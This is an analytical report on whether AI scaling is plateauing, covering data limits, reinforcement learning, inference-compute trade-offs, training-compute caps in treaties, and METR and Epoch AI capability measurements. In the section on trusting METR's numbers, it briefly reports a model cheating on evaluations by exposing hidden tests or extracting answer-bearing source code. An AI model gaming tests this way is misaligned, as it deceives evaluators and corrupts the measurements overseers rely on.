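*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) reports that developers of frontier models are starting to reuse text as the supply from the web runs out. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau by 2030 because of bottlenecks such as data or energy, but find it equally plausible that progress will continue at its current rate or speed up.

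Developers can make up for a shortage of text by using better text, repeating what they have, or having models write more. Better text reduces the number of tokens they need. Besiroglu and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that the optimal number of tokens per weight was lower for higher-quality data.

Bryant and Liu's formula for repetition separates the number of examples a model sees, T, from the number of distinct ones, D:

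L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h)

h = a × N^(−α) + b × T^(−β) + c × N^γ × D^(−δ)

E is the floor and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The first term of h falls as the model gets larger, and the second falls as training gets longer, even on repeated examples. The third represents overfitting, which happens when a model memorizes its examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. This term rises with model size and falls only as the number of distinct examples grows.

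The formula therefore predicts that, on a fixed stock of text, making a model larger past a certain size worsens the best attainable loss, even with unlimited compute. When Bryant and Liu trained image classifiers on 60,000 handwritten digits, this turning point came at about 250,000 weights. They also tested the formula on three other small tasks and on five published sets of language-model runs, one of which included repeated text. It predicted held-out results better than the competing formulas in 16 of 18 tests. These results mean that a limit on data could also limit how much compute is useful, though they don't show where the turning point would be for a frontier model.

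Liu and Gore doubt that a lack of distinct text limits training. In their theory, the loss falls as the number of training steps grows, and more text has helped mainly because each step normally uses fresh text. Once a collection is large and varied enough, going over it again could lower the loss further. But most of the runs they analyze made close to a single pass over their text, so they cannot tell from this data whether a second or tenth pass would work as well. Bryant and Liu have more direct evidence about repeated passes, though mostly from small models.

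Model-written text is harder to assess. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small models on text that even simpler models had generated. They did this to vary the complexity of the text, not to increase the supply of training data. They estimated a floor of 3.18 for human-written educational web pages, 3.81 for text from a two-layer model and 4.04 for text from a one-layer model. A higher floor means that more of the text is unpredictable noise, with less structure to learn. A model that trains only on another model's unfiltered output can at best learn to imitate that model.

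Filtering might get around this. If a program can check the output, as with code that has to pass tests, developers can keep only what is correct, and the result may be better than the generator's average output. Reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of checking. Generating and checking all those answers takes compute, so a shortage of human text might increase a state's demand for chips.

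### From loss to finished tasks

Governments don't care about prediction error on web pages, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth gains in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability. Fogelson and colleagues give a simple way to relate loss to capability. If L is the reducible loss, the chance of producing the right token is roughly e^(−L). An answer that requires T tokens to all be right then succeeds with probability e^(−L × T).

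The table below applies this to the formula with exponent 0.155. One column shows the success rate on answers that depend on ten tokens, and the last shows how many tokens an answer can depend on for the model to have an even chance of getting it right.

| Training compute, FLOP | Reducible loss | Success on ten-token answers | Tokens at an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.85 | 0.02% | 0.8 |
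| 10²² | 0.42 | 1.6% | 1.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.20 | 13% | 3.4 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.10 | 37% | 6.9 |
| 10²⁸ | 0.05 | 61% | 14 |
| 10³⁰ | 0.02 | 79% | 29 |

The success rate follows an S-curve. A hundredfold increase in compute adds less than 2 percentage points at the start, 24 in the middle and 17 at the end, and later gains would be smaller. Over the same range, the reducible loss keeps halving and the value in the last column keeps doubling. A researcher might conclude that scale does nothing for this task after testing only the two smallest models, or that progress had stopped after testing only models far beyond the end of the table.

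The levels in the table are unrealistic, since models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP routinely write long correct answers. Most tokens in an answer can vary without making it wrong, and average loss on web text is a poor guide to how often a model gets the important ones right. The shapes are more informative, since benchmark scores tend to follow S-curves when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

Long tasks work in the same way, with steps in place of tokens. Besides its arithmetic on accuracy per step and task length, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports experiments in which models were given the necessary plan and knowledge and only had to carry out the steps. Larger models carried out many more steps correctly than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost always right on a single step. Accuracy per step also fell as the tasks went on, because models made more mistakes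 after seeing their own earlier ones. Making models larger did not fix this on its own, so the simple arithmetic overestimates how long a task models can complete when they can't reason before each step.

It may be too pessimistic in another way. If errors fall in proportion to the reducible loss, the length of feasible tasks doubles with every 88-fold increase in effective compute. Even at the 14-fold yearly growth that Gundlach and colleagues assume for a leading developer, each doubling would take about 20 months, whereas Fogelson and colleagues assume seven months for the best models. So either pre-training reduces the errors that matter on long tasks faster than it reduces loss on ordinary text, or much of the improvement comes from later training and inference-time compute.

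### An argument for a wall

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) interprets the flattening of benchmark scores as a limit on scaling itself. Shukla plots MMLU-Pro scores against training compute and draws an S-curve through two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵. The curve reaches 90 percent at 10²⁵ FLOP, a score Shukla treats as a stand-in for human-level general intelligence, and levels off near 95 percent. On this curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than one beyond 10²⁷. Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the way to general intelligence.

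MMLU-Pro accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so it must eventually flatten whether or not the models are nearing a limit of their own. Shukla tried several other curves and found that they converged at high compute, but the ones the essay names are also S-curves with a ceiling, so their agreement adds little evidence. Two models are also too few to determine the height of that ceiling. If the score does stop near 95 percent, one possible reason is that some questions have wrong or ambiguous answers.

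By Shukla's numbers, raising accuracy from 90 to 95 percent takes 5.6 times the compute but halves the number of wrong answers. For someone who has to find and correct each mistake, that is a large improvement for a modest increase in compute.

Shukla also uses the wrong exponent for compute. The value it uses, 0.34, is the exponent on model size in Hoffmann's formula. The exponent on compute is 0.155, well outside the 25 percent margin that Shukla allows. With 0.34, less than eight times the compute would halve the reducible loss, and the remaining gains would be used up within a few tenfold increases. With 0.155, each tenfold increase reduces the loss by less, but the gains continue over more than twice as many increases. Progress is therefore expensive for developers, but the curve gives negotiators no obvious place to put a ceiling.

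The evidence for a wall would be better if models trained in the same way with increasing compute stopped improving on tasks that none of them could yet do reliably. Shukla presents no such results and expects progress to continue by other means, including better architectures, more post-training and more computation at inference.

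## Experiments on reinforcement learning and inference-time compute

Loss curves describe pre-training, but developers now also spend large amounts of compute after it. They use reinforcement learning to train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and they let finished models reason for longer or try a problem many times. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. So even if gains from pre-training leveled off, a state might still benefit a lot from more compute.

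### How the two methods work

In reinforcement learning, a model makes perhaps 16 attempts at a problem, such as a competition math question. A program marks each attempt right or wrong, so nobody has to write out a solution. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely.

The algorithm learns from the contrast between good and bad attempts. If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model comes to solve some every time and still never solves the rest.

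The benefit of repeated attempts at inference is easy to calculate. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For a problem that a model solves 1 percent of the time, about 230 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. If the model solves it 0.01 percent of the time, the same chance requires about 23,000 attempts. Someone also has to recognize the right answer, which is easy for code that must pass a test and hard for strategic advice.

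### Early measurements of the exchange

If inference can replace training, a state under a training cap needs to know how much inference compute that would take. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off for Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself and searches through a tree of possible moves before each turn. Larger networks and longer runs used more training compute, and larger trees used more inference compute. On the 9×9 board, a player trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth of the inference compute to play equally well. This trade-off held until the tree had shrunk to a single position.

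Performance in the board game Hex has an upper limit, because perfect play exists. Well below that limit, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Two perfect players would gain nothing from more compute. But each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Two rivals confined to one board size would eventually have enough compute to play perfectly, but they might never reach that point if they could keep moving to larger boards.

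Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) extended this work to language models and other systems in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, published by the research institute Epoch AI. Their estimates depend heavily on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 10-fold | 10- to 100-fold |
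| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | about 100-fold | 100- to 1,000-fold |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold |

The last row is the least certain. Villalobos and Atkinson saw trade-offs this large only in programming and formal mathematics, and they extrapolated well beyond their data. On an easier set of math problems, more attempts eventually stopped helping.

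These large multiples apply to a very small base. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and 3 × 10¹¹ to run once. Even a millionfold increase in the compute for a single run would bring it to only about a millionth of the training compute.

A year later, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* that adapting how a model uses inference compute to the difficulty of each question was more than four times as efficient as sampling many answers and choosing the best. With total compute held equal, a small model using this approach could outperform one 14 times its size, but only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time.

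### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

The largest published study of how reinforcement learning scales found plateaus. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip. Most of their runs trained a model with eight billion weights on about 53,000 math problems, with 1,000 of these held back for testing. They fitted this curve to the results:

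R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems that the model gets right after C units of compute, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues estimated B at about 2 for their final training recipe. At that value, three times the midpoint compute yields 90 percent of the possible gain, and ten times yields 99 percent. Well past the midpoint, a further tenfold increase in compute leaves about 1 percent of the gap to the ceiling, whereas in pre-training it leaves about 70 percent of the reducible loss. The gains from reinforcement learning on a fixed model and a fixed set of problems therefore level off much more sharply than those from pre-training.

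The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. In a comparison of methods, their recipe leveled off near 61 percent, so the curve's ceiling was not simply the maximum score on the test.

But changes in the set-up could raise the ceiling. With an earlier recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, and larger batches of problems had a similar effect. A much bigger model surpassed the small one's performance using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. When the researchers removed improvements from the final recipe one at a time, though, most versions approached nearly the same ceiling at different speeds. This suggests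 that the model and the problems determine most of the limit once the methods are reasonably good.

It can be hard to tell from early training whether a model's performance will level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-weight model on math problems and another on math and programming. They fitted two curves to the first 200 training steps of each run, one with a ceiling and one that rises forever with the logarithm of compute. Both curves fitted almost perfectly, so nobody could have told from the fits which run would flatten. The researchers then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The math run stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the mixed run flattened and stayed closer to the curve with one.

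They also tested whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They compared models before and after training, with one attempt per problem and with 1,024. Most often, training raised success on the first attempt but reduced the number of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in math. In these cases, the original model could already have found the answers with enough inference compute. On a puzzle task called BoxNet, however, training raised success on the first attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and success within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that both patterns can arise when training only changes how often a model uses strategies it already has.

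The convergence argument from the mathematical models is weaker here. Gundlach and colleagues based it on AI models approaching a fixed distribution of human text, and they are unsure whether it holds when AI models learn from their own output or from problems chosen to suit them.

### What each step of improvement costs

The first gains from reinforcement learning took little compute. OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, did far better than its likely predecessor on math and science tests without much more training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that gains requiring so little compute were nearly exhausted.

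Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, which plot scores on AIME, a math competition, against compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The second gain is half the first even in log-odds, which do not flatten as a score approaches 100 percent. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same improvement, so matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. A chart for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, shows a similar slope, as the score rises from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

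To compare reinforcement learning with pre-training, Ord treated a hundredfold increase in training compute, roughly the step between successive GPT models up to GPT-4, as worth a thousandfold increase in inference. Matching that with reinforcement learning takes twice as many tenfold steps, or a millionfold increase. The thousandfold figure is at the high end of the estimates. If a tenfold increase in training compute is worth only a 15-fold increase in inference, as Jones found, the same step is worth a 225-fold increase in inference and about a 50,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, which is still far more than any developer could afford soon.

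Scaling up reinforcement learning adds more to total training compute when it already makes up a large share of that total. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9 percent. If it uses as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from the developer xAI suggested that, by July 2025, its model Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

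Ord therefore expected inference to become the main way to turn more compute into capability. He also wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pre-training had stalled, but Bengio and colleagues found that developers were still training larger models and getting better performance from them.

The shift to inference-time compute matters for governance because a developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. A capability that depends on long reasoning may therefore be affordable for a few important tasks long before the public can afford it. The shift also means that a model's capability isn't fixed when training ends. Ord warned that scaling inference could undermine rules based on training compute, since a permitted model might perform like a prohibited one if its owner spent enough on each answer.

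Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. It objects that Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts whose compute axes have no numbers, and that better algorithms can change the slopes. In the experiments by Khatri's team, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as an older one on a logarithmic scale of compute. If reinforcement learning became twice as effective per tenfold increase in compute, Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to 100.

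Epoch AI also expects the cost of inference to become less of a burden over time. In April 2025, an OpenAI model used 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, another OpenAI model used 5 million to reach about the same score. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year across tasks. This is a problem for a treaty that limits only training, because inference can substitute for training and gets cheaper every year.

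### A forecast that reasoning gains would slow

In May 2025, Josh You argued in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* that reinforcement-learning compute could not keep growing at its early pace. OpenAI had used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and released the two models four months apart. The article cited Ege Erdil's estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning, while the largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶. If reinforcement-learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with total training compute within perhaps a year. After that it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow too.

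The compute part of the forecast has held up well. According to xAI's own chart, Grok 4 reached parity within two months. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These figures cover all uses of compute, but at these rates the compute used for reinforcement learning cannot keep growing tenfold every few months.

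The expected slowdown in capability has not happened. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. That was too soon to test the forecast fully, but models have continued to improve since. You had allowed for this, noting that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the earlier gains. Developers also get more out of their chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

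### A training cap ten times lower

Suppose a treaty lowers the limit on training runs from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can try to make up the difference with inference, and Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, provides a measured exchange rate. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens of output to score 70 percent. Those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. (The article gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25, but its token counts imply 14.)

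A smaller model uses less compute for each token, so the difference in compute is smaller than the difference in tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight. If both developers split their compute between weights and text as Hoffmann's team recommended, the comparison is:

| | Trained with 10²⁵ FLOP | Trained with 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 250 billion | 79 billion |
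| FLOP per token of output | 5.0 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Tokens needed to score 70 percent | 111,300 | 1.6 million |
| Inference compute for the whole test, FLOP | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |

The capped developer uses 4.5 times as much inference compute to get the same score, an extra 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP each time it runs the test. But it used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP less for training, enough to cover the extra inference for about 45 million runs. The larger model would use five trillion tokens for that many runs.

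How long the saving lasts depends on who uses the model. Villalobos and Atkinson imagined a public service with 300 million users who each ask for 1,000 tokens a day. If its work resembled the test, the service would use up the saving in about 17 days, and the extra compute it needed under the cap would then exceed the saving by more each day. A government laboratory would take almost 14 years to use up the saving if it had 1,000 researchers, each doing work that would take the larger model a million tokens a day. With the higher ratio of 25, both periods would be about half as long.

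The lower cap would therefore burden a mass-market company far more than a government that wanted a small number of very good answers. This complicates arms control because a rival's weapons designers and intelligence services are likely to want only a few such answers.

The exchange rate is rough because many of the training-compute figures are estimates and the models being compared differ in more than compute. Developers also tend to train smaller models on more text than Hoffmann's team recommended. Still, a ratio of 14 is close to Jones's 15 for Hex and within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for language tasks.

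### Where substitution stops

Extra reasoning can make up for only a limited amount of missing training. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores rise with the number of tokens and then level off, and models trained with more compute score higher at any given number of tokens. On most tests, the number of tokens at which scores level off has increased over time, but they still level off. Fogelson and colleagues note that returns to inference have so far also diminished sharply for time horizons, even though that metric has no maximum.

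Larger models gain more from extra inference compute on difficult tasks. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the second took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. The comparison covers only two models, but it fits the finding by Snell's team that extra inference compute helps on tasks where a model already has some success. In the formula for repeated attempts, if the chance of success on each attempt (p) is zero, increasing the number of attempts (N) doesn't help.

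The gains from different techniques can add up, but Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to replace at most a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in training compute, unless answers were easy to check.

A developer might get past these limits by using inference to produce training data. AlphaZero works this way. Its tree search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, the network learns to imitate them, and the next search starts from a stronger network. In Jones's experiments, this loop took the network from random moves to perfect play without any human games. A language model could similarly reason at length about many problems, and its developer could train a successor of the same size to give the best answers directly.

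Ruiloba Portilla considers this loop a greater threat to training limits than long reasoning by finished models. The evidence is indirect, since outsiders can't see how developers produce their data. But Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year. Producing long solutions for training gets cheaper for the same reasons. A treaty would have to specify whether the compute used to write and check those solutions counts toward the successor's training. If it doesn't, a developer could do most of the work of training the successor outside the cap.

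### What this means for a cap on training alone

Each plateau in these experiments appeared while something else stayed fixed. With more reinforcement learning, performance leveled off for a given model and set of problems, but a larger model or longer answers raised the ceiling. With more inference, performance leveled off for a given amount of training, but more training raised the ceiling. A state that sees one of these curves flatten has learned that it should use additional compute elsewhere, not that it has enough.

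A training cap has some force because, with methods held constant, it also limits how much inference can add. Its effect depends largely on how far the cap is below the frontier. If the cap were ten times below the frontier, a determined government could use more inference compute to recover most of the loss on its most important tasks. At 1,000 times below, inference could make up the difference only in special cases, and even those would need much more compute per answer.

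Unfortunately, the special cases include some that rivals worry about. Villalobos and Atkinson named hacking and chip design as important tasks where a program might be able to check answers easily. An attacker who can test an exploit on a copy of the target system can fail thousands of times and keep trying. Better post-training could weaken the cap further. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that some techniques improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would, for less than 1 percent of the training cost.

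Under a cap on training, developers could shift to using more compute for inference, much as the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile after the 1972 freeze on launchers. A cap on hardware would restrict training and inference together, because both run on the same chips, but it would also restrict every ordinary use of AI.

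## The record of released models

Laboratory experiments change one thing at a time, but developers spend their money on whatever helps most. Released models therefore show the combined effect of larger training runs, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better data. This year's models are much better than last year's on most measures, and progress has sped up on the best-known one, so the combination is still producing gains.

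### How METR measures progress

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon as a measure in March 2025. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and takes the average time of their successful attempts as the length of each task. It then has an AI agent try every task several times and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the curve as logistic, and in its usual form it is

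p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, p is the model's chance of success, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. METR also reports the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which is h × 4^(−1/b). If b were 1, that would be a quarter of h.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success applies across tasks of that length, not to each one. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A long task must also be a single coherent piece of work, so METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems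 as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year.

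As of May 2026, METR had seen no evidence that the growth was slowing, so it did not fit an S-curve to it. But the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so the trend would give little warning of a plateau, and small differences in the data would put the curve's ceiling in very different places.

### How far to trust the numbers

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. METR's original analysis treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its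 harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that could also change the doubling time.

The record is weakest on long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Two specialists who each did fifty 32-hour tasks would work 3,200 hours in total.

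Models soon became too capable for even the larger task set to measure reliably. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that only weeks later METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks gave unreliable readings above 16 hours.

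The rise from 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November implies a doubling time of nearly eight months, but it is not good evidence that progress has slowed sharply. The February figure could have been anywhere in its wide interval, and the November figure comes from different tasks.

Models can also cheat on evaluations. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exposed a task's hidden tests or extracted source code that contained the answer. It did so more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up, and its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

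Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Outside that range, each doubling of task length adds about the same difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive, but all the growth in task length since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes.

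### Reports of a slowdown in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting less out of their larger training runs than they had hoped. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. It did worse on competition mathematics than o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason.

ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that developers had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, without any very large jumps in capability. There had been a reasonable case for expecting an eight-hour time horizon by then, but GPT-5 fell far short of it.

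Yet the same post found that progress had sped up. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Reports of weak returns to pre-training could therefore have been accurate without AI leveling off, because developers were making faster gains elsewhere. Even a training run that matches the scaling laws' predictions can disappoint people who expected a leap, because ten times the compute still leaves 70 percent of the reducible loss.

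The slowdown reports are a warning for negotiators. A government that signed a training cap in late 2024 because larger runs no longer seemed worthwhile would have seen the longest horizon grow at least tenfold over the next two years. It might well have concluded that it had underestimated what it was giving up, even if much of that growth would also have happened under the cap.

### Epoch AI's index and saturated tests

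Epoch AI's capability index is a broader measure than task length. It uses Ho and colleagues' method to combine many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

Fogelson and colleagues note that scores on this kind of scale rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about the same number of points.

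The yearly gain then depends on how fast developers add compute. The compute used in the largest training runs has historically grown fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes 17 months. If it grew only threefold a year, as OpenAI's total compute spending now does, a tenfold increase would take 25 months, and compute would add about a third less to the index each year. Progress might then appear to be stalling even though the relationship between compute and the index hadn't changed.

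The index has to keep adding harder tests because models keep getting near-perfect scores on the old ones. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. A successor could do mathematics that Astra can't and still gain at most two points. OpenAI also reports that Astra has already helped solve long-standing open problems, which the benchmark can't measure.

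Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability is a proper scale, on which a unit always means the same amount of improvement. Without such a scale, neither "exponential progress" nor "hitting the wall" has a clear meaning for capability as a whole. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a chart to identify a stopping point, but it matters less for a government concerned with a specific capability, such as running a cyber operation from start to finish.

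### Work that is hard to check

Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but all three are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. It found no acceleration on a fourth, a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

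METR's tasks have a similar bias, but its November report added some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were getting better at hard-to-score tasks too, and that they usually matched or beat skilled humans on coding and optimization.

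Epoch AI has tested models on work that its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the main findings.

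But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent in that round. If the two rounds are comparable, that is a 17-point improvement on its predecessor in a month. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent, though it roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. Models with similar index scores can evidently differ greatly on the work a particular user needs.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports much wider gaps, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. Forecasters had used Epoch AI's index to estimate a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability for the best models in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 177 times the horizon at Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

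Part of this discrepancy comes from the estimate. METR's own measurements reached 27 hours at 50 percent reliability, and the 80 percent horizon must be shorter. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Some of the tasks staff tried may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. The remaining gap is very large, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

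Models can also be unreliable on tasks that look easy. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in an image, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in longer tasks.

Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. If that weakness lasts, or if people and organizations are slow to change how they work, governments might see little economic return from the next generation of models for some years. They could then conclude that they would lose less by pausing. A military planner might still see a large loss, because finding software vulnerabilities is a task whose results a program can check, not an open-ended one.

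Many customers already have all the capability they need for a given job. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks can't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, let alone a later and more expensive model. They built their benchmark around the fields where they think the best models will matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology and automated AI research. Rival governments care about the same fields, so the fact that many ordinary users have enough capability is little evidence that states would feel they did.

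### Leaders and followers

If extra compute improved models very little, developers with less of it would stay close to the leaders. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now come from China and are some months behind the best closed models. Fogelson and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that found open-weight models often matched closed ones within a year. In the leaderboard data that Raman and colleagues analyzed, the gap in users' votes has also narrowed since 2024.

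However, a shorter delay doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in capability. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months and a follower is a year behind. The leader's horizon is then 3.3 times the follower's. If the doubling time shortens to 3.6 months and the delay halves to six months, the leader's horizon is still 3.2 times the follower's.

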